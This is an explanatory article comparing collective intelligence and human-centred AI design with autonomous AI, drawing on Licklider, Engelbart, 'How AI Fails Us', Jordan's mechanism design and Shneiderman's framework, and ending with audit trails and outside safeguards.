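# Collective intelligence and human-centred AI as alternatives to autonomous AI

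## What are collective intelligence and human-centred AI, and what are they alternatives to?

Collective intelligence and human-centred AI are two approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) that aim to make people and groups more capable while people continue to make the decisions. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems with its tools and rules. The term also refers to a research vision of building AI to increase that ability. Human-centred AI is a design approach that aims for powerful automation that people understand, direct and take responsibility for. Supporters of both approaches present them as alternatives to autonomous AI, which pursues a task or goal through many steps without a person making decisions along the way.

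Autonomous AI today usually takes the form of an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a laboratory instrument. Autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that picks a flight and waits for its user to approve the payment is less autonomous than one that pays without asking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. It is often associated with autonomy but is a separate idea, because a system could outperform every expert in every field and still do nothing until someone asked it a question.

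Automation also differs from augmentation. Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person did. For example, a client enters the plot, budget and number of bedrooms into a program, which returns finished plans without an architect drawing anything. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person better at a task, or able to do a new one, while the person still does the work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside at a computer screen. The architect tries out layouts, enters the dimensions of floors and walls, and looks at the result from the road. The computer, his "clerk", redraws the scene and does the calculations. When he checks for sun glare, it calculates that one window will throw a strong reflection at passing drivers for half an hour early on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what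 to do about it. The same machine can both augment and automate. Engelbart's clerk augments the architect and automates much of what a draughtsman did.

### Imitating people, or extending them

The disagreement is about as old as the field. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) begins its history of the disagreement with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which aimed to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. On this view, AI should copy the human mind. Four years later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed an alternative.

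In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. The proposal followed from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, though he knew that one man observing himself was a poor sample. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then a few seconds seeing what they meant. His argument rests on complementarity, the idea that people and AI have different strengths, so each can supply what the other lacks. The computers he described were fast and accurate but could perform only a few elementary operations,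 whereas people were slow and noisy but could change their plans when new information came in.

Licklider predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much better than a person alone, but not that it would always do better than a machine alone. He thought it entirely possible that machines would come to outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them, so he presented the partnership as an interim arrangement. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines might do militarily significant thinking by themselves around 1980. By Licklider's reckoning, that left 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case therefore gives little reason to keep people in the work once machines can do it alone, and later advocates have had to find one.

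Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, had the broader goal of augmenting human intellect, by which he meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. He wanted to improve the combination of a trained person and their tools, language and methods, with the computer as only one of the tools. He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. His strategy was to go for the quickest gains first, starting with better tools for computer programmers, and use those gains to get the next ones. This self-improving loop is a precursor of today's plans to have AI systems do AI research, though Engelbart's loop had people in it. The Doug Engelbart Institute insists in *Historic Firsts* that technology was never his main subject, and that he was driven by a vision for humanity's collective abilities.

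*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* (Stefik, 2023) distinguishes between two traditions. One builds computers that help people solve problems better together, and the other builds computers that use intelligence autonomously to do things for people. The first tradition has a strong record. Licklider later founded the US defence research office that funded Engelbart's laboratory, and Stefik cites two historians who credit the vision of augmentation with helping to drive the development of personal computing, graphical interfaces and the internet. But those successes came before computers could do much by themselves, so they are weak evidence about what happens now that computers can.

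### Starting from the group, or from the user

One argument for collective intelligence is that a group can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time about whether a patient has a certain disease, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441), which together is 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such doctors the figure is about 84 per cent. The gain depends on the doctors' independence. If they all copy the same program's answer, their vote is right exactly as often as the program is.

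Besides voting, groups divide up work, argue, check one another and keep records. Supporters of collective intelligence look for intelligence in these arrangements as much as in individual minds. The essay *How AI Fails Us* proposes collective intelligence as a direction for AI and gives Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as existing examples, as Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Systems of Concern*.

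Human-centred AI comes from the study of how people use computers, and people use the term loosely. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) lists privacy, fairness, explainability and individual well-being among the field's concerns, and treats augmentation as one of several possible purposes of a system. The strand that competes most directly with autonomous AI comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues in his framework that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of user control.

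Engelbart's architect shows how the two visions differ. A human-centred designer asks whether the architect can see what the clerk has done, steer it, and undo it. Someone who starts from collective intelligence is more interested in what happens after the architect saves the file. In Engelbart's story, another architect, the builder or the client can then load the design, move around in it and attach notes for the others. A good interface does not determine who may add notes, how the notes combine into a better building, or who settles disagreements, because these depend on the group and its rules.

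Elmqvist and colleagues argue that the usual human-centred frameworks leave aside the political question of who should control AI development and for whose benefit, and that some well-known calls for augmentation treat people as end-users when they could be co-designers. They work in participatory design, which grew out of projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s and takes communities as its basic unit. Their criticism is fair, but it identifies an omission more than a conflict between the two approaches, because a single system could give its user real control and also be accountable to the community it affects.

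### The case for autonomous AI

The best-known statement of the opposing aim is in the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Supporters of collective intelligence object both to including autonomy in the definition and to judging machines by whether they outperform people at their jobs. But the charter also commits the company to using its influence so that AGI benefits everyone, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, as less about the future and more about the present, and more political in tone.

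The case for autonomy is that a system that needs a person at every step cannot go faster than the person, and skilled people are scarce. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which first made chores easier and later brought larger gains through what people did with the power. They expect AI to help people make sense of a medical bill, start a small business or care for an ageing parent, and they want everyone on Earth to have a "personal AGI". They also want an automated AI researcher, partly for safety reasons. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard research problem, and they think researchers will not solve it quickly enough without AI systems that test ideas and find mistakes alongside them. These are a company's hopes for its own product, but anyone who wants to slow such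 systems down still has to consider the people who would wait longer for a treatment.

People on both sides want humans to stay in charge. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and call that future both unfulfilling and dangerous. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) goes further and calls for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The two sides differ over where people's judgement enters. Altman and Pachocki stress people's role in setting direction and deciding what is worth doing, while AI systems do a growing share of the research. In Licklider's account, people also formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results. Collective intelligence and human-centred AI both stay closer to Licklider, on the view that people who stop taking part in the work will eventually lose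 the ability to direct it.

By late 2026, autonomous systems have improved a lot, but unevenly. The Hindustan Times's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model OpenAI launched in September can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" only days after Altman had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take people, and on its original measure the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated that work in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. Models' judgement has lagged behind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated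 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. METR estimated that at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. Yet according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's researchers were still using their models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, which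 is closer to augmentation than talk of an AGI era suggests.

### Three claims

The case for choosing collective intelligence or human-centred AI over such systems depends on three claims, and each can fail separately.

Matteucci and colleagues argue that collective intelligence and human-centred AI can deliver most of the benefits that people expect from autonomous AI. Whether they can depends on how much speed and quality a task loses when a person stays involved, and that may differ a great deal between designing a building and searching for a drug.

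Collective intelligence and human-centred AI keep decisions subject to people's judgement, in practice as well as on paper. Someone with the power to overrule a machine may never use that power. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output that their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject. Koon expects people to become more inclined to defer to AI as life gets more complicated, AI gets better at solving problems and its reasoning becomes harder to follow.

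Companies and governments can choose collective intelligence and human-centred AI despite competition from rivals who build autonomous systems. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories were holding themselves to comparable standards.

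## What does the collective-intelligence programme propose in place of autonomous AI?

Proponents of collective intelligence would put money and talent into many systems that help people work, trade and decide together, instead of into one general system that outperforms them. The best-known statement of the programme is *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). Its seven authors include economists, a political theorist and a machine-learning researcher, and some of them worked at Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI. They oppose what they call "actually existing AI", meaning both the AI that the most powerful laboratories build and the future those laboratories say they are working towards. They avoid the term AGI because many of them doubt that its meaning is definite enough to oppose.

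They find three shared commitments in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. Human competition means measuring progress against people and aiming to overtake them. Autonomy means treating independence from human input as the mark of an intelligent machine. They see the third, centralisation, in which a small group of engineers ends up directing the capital and making the decisions, more as a result of the other two than as a goal.

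### The case against matching people

Siddarth and colleagues accept machines that do what people do badly. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, because it took on a task that medical scientists needed done and that computers already did better than people. They object to making human parity the goal. They point out that video conferencing helps people communicate without imitating any human ability. Aiming at work that is economically valuable today also treats today's economy as fixed, even though programming had no economic value before computers existed.

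Their most precise argument is in a footnote, where they compare automation to the "uncanny valley", the dip in people's liking for animated figures that look almost but not quite human. They argue that progress on a task does the least good when the machine is close to human level. Suppose an employer pays a clerk £20 an hour, above the market rate, to keep good staff, and the clerk's next-best job would pay £15. A machine that does the same work for £30 an hour displaces nobody. If the price falls to £19, the employer switches and saves £1, but the clerk loses £5, so together they are £4 worse off. At £2, the employer saves £18 and the clerk still loses £5, so together they are £13 better off than at the start.

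The result depends on the gap between the clerk's two wages. If the next-best job also paid £20, the £19 machine would be a small gain. Economists think such gaps are common because of taxes, employers' market power and above-market pay. But the argument is weaker against laboratories that want to go far beyond human level than against those that would stop there. In the example, the £19 machine does harm but the £2 machine brings a benefit, so a supporter of autonomous AI could reply that we should get through the harmful stage quickly. The clerk would still end up £5 an hour worse off, which is a reason for compensation, but Siddarth and colleagues don't find promises of later redistribution credible.

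### Intelligence as a property of groups

Proponents of collective intelligence argue that the pursuit of autonomous AI misunderstands what intelligence is. In their view, the ability to solve problems and make plans belongs mainly to societies and cultures, and individuals draw on it. They cite research on cultural evolution which found that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly where they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering things together, even though their brains were the same as those of people who had such institutions.

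Proponents also argue that most goals worth pursuing are too complicated for any one system to optimise. Even writing down one student's preferences over every possible timetable at a typical university would take more storage than all the computers on Earth have. A system that is short of computing power will therefore do better by working with other minds and machines than by working alone.

They argue that autonomy also makes systems more vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a system that optimises a number to overdo whatever the number measures. For example, a social media company may maximise clicks, which are a poor guide to whether its users are satisfied. They propose building limited systems and embedding them in social life, where people can notice when the number no longer tracks what they want. They see a step in this direction in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's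 proposal that machines should stay uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people, though they note that such a machine would have much less autonomy.

The social media example is evidence against this remedy as much as for it. The algorithms that pick posts are narrow and run inside huge social networks, yet being limited and embedded in social life did not make them safe for users, who had no say in what the algorithms maximised. This suggests that people are protected by the power to change a system's goal, which a designer could include or omit whether the system is autonomous or limited.

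### Central control

Siddarth and colleagues trace centralisation to the way laboratories claim success. A laboratory that wants credit for a machine that thinks by itself has a reason to give the machine as many resources as possible and involve as few people as possible. Their example is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in a single year, and a company of about 150 people directed the money. They find that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975.

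Soviet planners knew too little about local conditions to plan for them, and people at lower levels made many of the decisions regardless of the plan. The authors expect AI laboratories to have the same trouble, and they rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that universal central planning will benefit all of humanity. This comparison goes too far, because a planning agency decides what factories make, while a laboratory that trains a model does not decide what its customers make with it. The comparison fits better where one company's choices about a model's values affect everyone who uses it, which also worries the authors.

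### Digital plurality

"How AI Fails Us" proposes "digital plurality", a mixture of projects rather than a single replacement, because prescribing one correct path would repeat the mistake it criticises. This alternative has three commitments. Complementarity means technology should work with existing people and institutions. Participation means people should help choose the goals as well as reach them. Mutualism means different technologies and institutions should build on one another, with none meant to make the others obsolete.

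They sort existing work by how far it departs from the dominant vision. People working on AI safety, AI ethics and universal basic income mostly accept that autonomous systems are coming and try to limit the damage. The authors consider this work useful but insufficient, and liken it to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They rate more highly the tools that drop either competition or autonomy, including Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology. They rate most highly the projects that drop all three commitments, such as Wikipedia, Taiwan's digital democracy and eBird, to which birdwatchers around the world have uploaded more than a billion records.

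Their recommendations to researchers and funders follow the same three headings:

- For complementarity, researchers would give up the goal of automating human labour, design systems that support workers, and go back to evaluate what earlier technologies did to labour markets.
- For participation, companies would pay people for the data and labour that go into AI, and a community whose data trained a model would have a say in its design and a share of the profits.
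- For mutualism, companies would measure and report how a technology shifts economic and political power, alongside their environmental and social reporting.

The authors offer general directions but don't say how much money should move, or what result would show that the move had failed. They also admit that they can't measure the combined value of the projects they favour, and they partly blame research programmes that never tried to measure it. That complaint is fair, but it leaves funders comparing a record of benchmark scores with a collection of promising anecdotes.

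### Markets and unequal information

Michael Jordan, the machine-learning researcher among the seven, later gave the programme a more mathematical form in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He starts from the same premise, that human intelligence is partly social. He thinks a large language model is as much like a culture as like a person, because its users deal indirectly with the vast number of people who wrote its training data.

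Behaviour that looks like a mistake in an individual can also make sense in a group. Jordan describes a maze in which a mouse finds food on the left twice as often as on the right. A mouse alone does best by always going left, yet real mice go left only about two times in three. If thirty mice share the maze and all go left, they miss the food on the right. If each goes left two times in three, about twenty go left and ten go right, which matches how the food is divided.

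Jordan thinks machine learning combines computation with statistics but makes too little use of economics. Its usual methods treat data as simply there to collect, but people and companies with a stake in a system's conclusions have reasons to hide data, select it or make it up. Gathering more data does not solve this, because somebody prefers to keep the missing facts private. The designer has to give people a reason to act honestly on what they know. Economists call this mechanism design. They start from the outcome they want and work backwards to rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

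One of his examples is a regulator that licenses self-driving cars. In an illustration with invented numbers, an unsafe car passes the regulator's test 5 per cent of the time, an application costs £10 million, and a licence is worth £1 billion. A company that privately knows its car is unsafe can still expect 0.05 × £1 billion = £50 million from applying, five times the cost, so it applies. If 90 unsafe cars and 10 safe ones apply, and every safe one passes, the regulator will on average license 14.5 cars, of which 4.5, nearly a third, are unsafe, even though the test has worked as intended.

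Jordan's solution, which he developed with the statistician Stephen Bates and others, is to offer companies a menu of contracts. In this example the regulator could cap the value of each licence, say by limiting how many cars the company may sell, so that an unsafe car earns back no more than the fee on average. With the 5 per cent test, the licence can be worth 20 times the fee, or £200 million, because 0.05 × £200 million = £10 million. With a stricter test that only 1 per cent of unsafe cars pass, it can be worth 100 times the fee, or the full £1 billion. (Statisticians call a multiplier of this kind an e-value: a score that averages at most one if the car is unsafe.)

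A company that gives its car a 60 per cent chance of passing the strict test expects £600 million from it, far more than the easier test could pay, so it chooses the strict one. A company that rates its chances at 15 per cent on the strict test and 90 per cent on the easier one expects £150 million from the first and £180 million from the second, so it chooses the easier one. A company that knows its car is unsafe expects to gain nothing from either. Each company uses its private knowledge without having to disclose it, and the regulator keeps control of its error rate. The scheme assumes that the regulator can enforce the caps and knows how often unsafe cars pass.

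Jordan's one working example, the music company UnitedMasters, is less rigorous. It links musicians, listeners and brands, and pays a musician when a brand uses a song. Jordan, who sits on its board and advised on its design, says it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and calls it a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. The number of sign-ups does not show how much the musicians earn, or whether they would have earned less elsewhere.

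### A national loop and local models

The United Kingdom has funded a version of the programme. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had advised the government to put collective intelligence at the core of its AI policy and predicted that the first funder to commit £10 million would have a lasting effect. The AI for Collective Intelligence hub, with seven universities and more than forty partner organisations, is one of nine national AI research hubs that share about £100 million. *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri et al., 2024) sets out the hub's strategy and defines collective intelligence as connected communities of people, devices, data and software that sense and interact in real time to get good outcomes at several scales.

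The strategy is a loop. Machine learning gathers and analyses data from a population, software agents use the results to inform what its members do, and their actions produce new data. The hub applies this loop to healthcare, finance, the environment, pandemics and cities.

In a pandemic, the gathering half would combine hospital tests, community tests and data from contact-tracing apps. It would also catch errors such as the faulty laboratory results that distorted British estimates of how fast COVID-19 was spreading. The informing half would advise officials on where to add testing or hospital capacity, and would show people risk scenarios tailored to them to make them more likely to follow government restrictions.

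In the pandemic example, people supply data and receive advice, while officials decide what the advice is for. This is quite different from what Siddarth and colleagues mean by participation. Other parts of the plan give people more to do, such as a project to help people with diabetes manage their condition together without giving up their privacy. Bullock and colleagues recognise that joining the two halves will take new governance as well as new software. Members of the hub also contributed to *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence*, by Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, which describes AI both as a tool for groups and as an actor that contributes to solutions directly, so the hub's version of the programme leaves room for AI agents.

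*Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving communities their own small local language models, or "LocalMs", to run alongside the large ones. AI agents with a duty of loyalty to a person, team or community would curate that person's or group's data and train their model. Privacy-protecting techniques would then combine many local models into larger ones, which the communities would own through trusts or cooperatives. These techniques could, for example, share what a model has learned without sharing the records it learned from. One suggested use is a platform for trading green energy, on which local models would check and exchange data about carbon emissions.

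No trial has tested the proposal, and two of its authors lead or helped to found projects that it cites as examples. It is also difficult for a small community to carry out, because such a community produces little data and may have no one with the time to run a model. Taylor has since shifted the emphasis from owning models to owning what goes into them. In a working paper described in Brookings' *How to use generative AI without losing your mind*, he and Kershlin Krishna argue that the balance of power between people and AI depends on who controls the context, meaning the personal information that people bring to the AI.

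### Societies without people

If intelligence is social, a society of machines might also be intelligent. *The Next Intelligence Explosion Will Be Distributed*, a forum post about research from the first half of 2026, describes two results that support this possibility. A team at Google reports that advanced reasoning models improve by simulating an internal debate in which different voices argue, check and reconcile their views. Researchers at Harvard and MIT gave a population of weak AI agents only market incentives, including auctions for the right to act and the threat of bankruptcy, and the agents organised themselves into a more capable system.

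The sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, has extended the idea of collective intelligence to groups of AI agents in an essay written with colleagues for *Science*. The network scientist Holme responds to that essay in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He summarises their reasoning as an analogy: people together solve problems that no individual could, so AI agents that socialise will do the same. Holme admires Evans but finds the analogy hollow. There is good reason for caution, since a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, like the doctors who copy one program's answer. But this is an engineering problem, because developers can train models differently or give them different information, and it would be unwise to rest the case for human involvement on it.

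Jordan's contracts don't need people either, since the company that chooses from the regulator's menu could be an AI agent. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) goes further and proposes markets in which learning agents also supply liquidity, settle claims and adapt the rules. The paper reports no trial. It says designers have to establish collective intelligence between people and AI, and warns that it will not follow from more capable agents.

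The claim that intelligence is social does not by itself imply that the group must include people. That requires a second claim. One candidate is that people know things the machines don't, such as what a particular patient will put up with or how a street floods. This is true today, but sensors and personal data could make it less true. The other candidate is that the system is meant to serve people's welfare, so people should choose its goals. Jordan takes this view when he writes that designers should understand and respect people's goals, whereas designers of artificial collectives assign goals to their agents. This second candidate holds however capable the machines become, but it is a claim about who ought to decide, so no discovery about the nature of intelligence can prove it.

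Another of the seven authors, the economist Glen Weyl, holds an extreme version of the social view. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025), he thinks superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. Those institutions have often harmed the people inside them, so the comparison gives grounds for concern as well as reassurance.

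### Whether autonomy centralises power

The argument about centralisation conflates a system's autonomy with centralised control over it. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, yet one company may own it and control everyone's access. An agent that runs on its user's own laptop may act for hours without instruction while its maker has no control over it.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, have made the second case realistic. In *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel gives the example of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at useful speed on a 2025 MacBook Pro. It scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. Raffel accepts that such indexes measure usefulness imperfectly. Stanley, a policy analyst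 at the American Civil Liberties Union, recalls that ChatGPT at first seemed inherently centralised, and argues that surprising progress with small models has made decentralised versions useful.

Running a model, however, is much cheaper than creating one. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects personalisation to happen on personal devices while a model's core capabilities still come from central training. A few companies would then decide what the model can do and could stop releasing new versions, though they couldn't take back the copies people already have. Open weights therefore weaken the claim that autonomy must centralise power over how AI is used. They do much less to weaken the claim that building the most capable systems concentrates power over development, which would also be true of a very expensive system without autonomy. A contributor to the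 Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that people often justify this concentration by citing economies of scale, an idea borrowed from industrial production.

Halpin (2025) offers a more radical critique in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*. He argues that AI took its idea of intelligence from the self-sufficient individual of Locke and Kant, and that AI's hidden purpose is to manage people to preserve existing power relations. He thinks this idea of intelligence fails even for large language models, which are statistical models of what people have written on the web. Like Siddarth and colleagues, he draws his alternative from Licklider and Engelbart, but he wants collective intelligence to lead beyond capitalism. Bird (2025), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, makes a similar appeal to his fellow language engineers, whom he accuses of supplying talent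 to plutocrats while pretending that their work is neutral.

Halpin and Jordan both want to replace AI's focus on the individual with collective intelligence, but they would build nearly opposite things. Jordan's main tools are prices, contracts and markets. In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues argued that capitalism was only part of the cause of the harms they described. They also blamed the habit of turning every question into a number to optimise, since social media companies maximise clicks even though clicks correlate poorly with things that matter to a business, such as whether customers are satisfied or plan to return. They added that the cryptocurrency business is at least as capitalist but does different kinds of harm. These examples show that technical ideas matter as well as profit, but they don't rule out Halpin's suspicion that companies adopted those ideas because they suited the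 people in charge.

### The 2021 verdict on productivity

Siddarth and colleagues predicted that the dominant path would be unproductive and said it was already slowing productivity growth, citing figures for the past half-century. US productivity growth halved after the mid-1970s. Automation displaced workers faster than new tasks created work for them, and Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that it accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality. These findings about automation are serious, but they provide little evidence about the AI that Siddarth and colleagues were criticising. Their longest productivity series ends in 2010, and they concede that automation in this period did not use the tools that people now call AI, though they trace the robotics behind it to an earlier generation of AI research.

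Later events count against part of the verdict. GPT-3 and its predecessors led to ChatGPT in 2022 and to the agents of 2026. METR estimates, though with uncertainty, that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, which would be strange if the approach were simply unproductive. The large central investment that the authors called misjudged also produced one of the augmenting tools they liked. Copilot, which they contrasted with "the GPT-3 paradigm", ran on a model that OpenAI made by training a GPT model further on computer code.

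Other parts of the verdict have held up better. The authors wrote that the danger was the goal of surpassing people as fast as possible, not the technologies, many of which they thought could help empower people. In 2026, Anthropic's own researchers still used their models mostly as assistants, the use the authors had recommended. Jordan has not changed his mind. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he calls the focus on AGI and superintelligence a harmful distraction for young researchers and says the debate still lacks economic thinking.

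The programme's strongest claim was that the money spent on autonomous AI would have done more good if spent on digital plurality. National productivity figures cannot settle this, because nobody has yet spent a comparable sum on digital plurality.

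## How does human-centred design combine powerful automation with human control?

Supporters of collective intelligence say more about where money and power should go than about how a single system should work for its user. Human-centred designers start with the user. They claim that a machine can do much of a task without taking control of it, which contradicts how engineers had thought about automation for decades.

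### One scale, from manual to autonomous

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and tells the person afterwards, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. If an email program drafts replies, for example, at level 5 it sends a reply when the user clicks "send", and at level 6 it sends the reply unless the user clicks "stop" within, say, thirty seconds.

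The list describes well who makes a particular decision. But it has only one dimension, so a designer who wants more automation has to accept less human control. Researchers later refined it by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Society of Automotive Engineers drew up a similar scale for cars, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Full autonomy stayed at the top of these scales, which made it look like the goal.

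*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) collects criticisms of thinking in terms of levels of autonomy. People who monitor an autonomous machine must work harder because they are unsure what it will do, and they often perform worse. The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2012 that the levels had been an unproductive basis for planning development. Sheridan himself expressed some concern in 2000 that people had taken them surprisingly seriously.

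### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman's replacement puts automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one, so a system can be high or low on each. A hospital pump that delivers morphine could go in any of the four quadrants, depending on its design.

A pain-medication pump with low automation and low control drips a fixed amount into the patient's arm, however much pain the patient is in. A button that releases a dose at every press gives the patient high control with little automation, but it lets a confused patient take a fatal overdose. A computer that set the dose from the time of day and the patient's pulse and breathing would combine high automation with low control, but none of those measurements shows how much pain the patient feels.

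In the fourth version, the patient presses the button and the computer checks the request. If each press releases 1 milligram and the pump then locks the button for ten minutes, the patient can receive about 6 milligrams an hour at most. The pump also stops and alerts a nurse if the patient's breathing slows, and it records every dose and every refused request. The patient still decides when they need relief, because only they can judge that, while the machine handles the counting and monitoring more reliably than a drowsy patient or a nurse looking after twenty patients could.

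Shneiderman wants designers to combine powerful automation with human control when a task is complex, poorly understood or different in every setting. When a task is predictable, a machine can do it with little supervision, as an automatic gearbox does. Tasks can also become more predictable over time. Standard lift shafts, for instance, let computers take over more control of lifts.

He also leaves room for full computer control and full human control. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, so its designers have to protect people through careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices already in use. People who play the piano or bake bread mostly want to do it themselves because they enjoy the activity itself.

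Designers can automate too much or leave too much to human control. Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had an automatic flight-control system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed. Too much human control can also kill. A breathalyser that locks the ignition can stop a drunk driver from starting a car, and an automatic speed limit can stop a train driver from taking a bend too fast.

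These examples also show that "human control" can mean control by different people. Compared with the simple button, the capped pump shifts some control from the patient, who can no longer choose a seventh milligram, to the staff who set the cap. An ignition lock takes control from the driver to protect everyone else on the road. The two axes are therefore independent only in a limited sense. A designer can add automation without reducing people's total control, but often has to decide who has that control, and the diagram does not help with that decision. Its axes also run from low to high without units, so two designers could reasonably put the same pump in different places.

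### Tools or teammates

In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman describes four kinds of product that fit the framework. He offers each as an alternative to a popular picture of AI as an independent or humanlike being.

- A supertool is his alternative to the intelligent agent that does a job for its user. It puts a lot of automation behind controls that the user operates directly. A digital camera, for example, can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture.
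- A tele-bot is his alternative to the robot teammate. A person operates it, often from a distance or with more precision than bare hands allow. Surgical robots help surgeons make finer incisions in organs that are difficult to reach.
- An active appliance is his alternative to the humanlike household robot. A dishwasher does its job after its owner has chosen a setting, and it doesn't need a face.
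- A control centre is his alternative to the system that runs without supervision. Shneiderman imagines regional centres that would supervise thousands of cars, much as air traffic controllers supervise planes, and would change speeds with the weather and track near misses.

Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate" for computers. He thinks designers who give it up will make better use of features that people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful algorithms, and will be clearer about which person is responsible. Xu (2026) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that AI systems that learn and act on their own initiative can be both tools and collaborators, provided that people keep the leading role and final authority.

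Anthropic's launch of Claude Tag in June 2026 provided a small practical test of this dispute. The product puts its AI model, Claude, into the workplace messaging service Slack, where anyone in a channel can give it a task. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in organisations, describes using it with his own team. Nobody on the team knew whether Claude was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator. It took orders from everyone, started threads and produced a lot of material, which caused confusion. This is one team's experience, and Mollick expects better organisation and prompting to help. But Shneiderman would expect this kind of trouble when people treat a tool as a colleague without deciding who directs it.

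Mollick also points out that AI is still mostly a technology for one person at a time. A company that gives a powerful AI to each of its 10,000 employees has 10,000 private accounts but gains no advantage as an organisation. Better controls for each employee would not fix this, which is one reason to want collective intelligence as well as good tools.

### Safeguards outside the machine

Shneiderman thinks a system needs safeguards beyond a good interface. He wants the team that builds it to keep audit trails, like aircraft flight recorders, to test the system against accepted benchmarks, and to keep checking its data for bias as circumstances change. The team's organisation should review failures and near misses, publish reports about the failures, and invite staff to report problems. Independent checks should come from outside bodies, including regulators, auditors, certifiers, professional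 associations, and insurers that compensate people when a system fails.

Engineers could use the morphine pump's log to see how often it refused a request, and the hospital could review every case in which a patient's breathing slowed dangerously. A regulator could compare the records of many hospitals, which might reveal a fault that looks like bad luck on a single ward.

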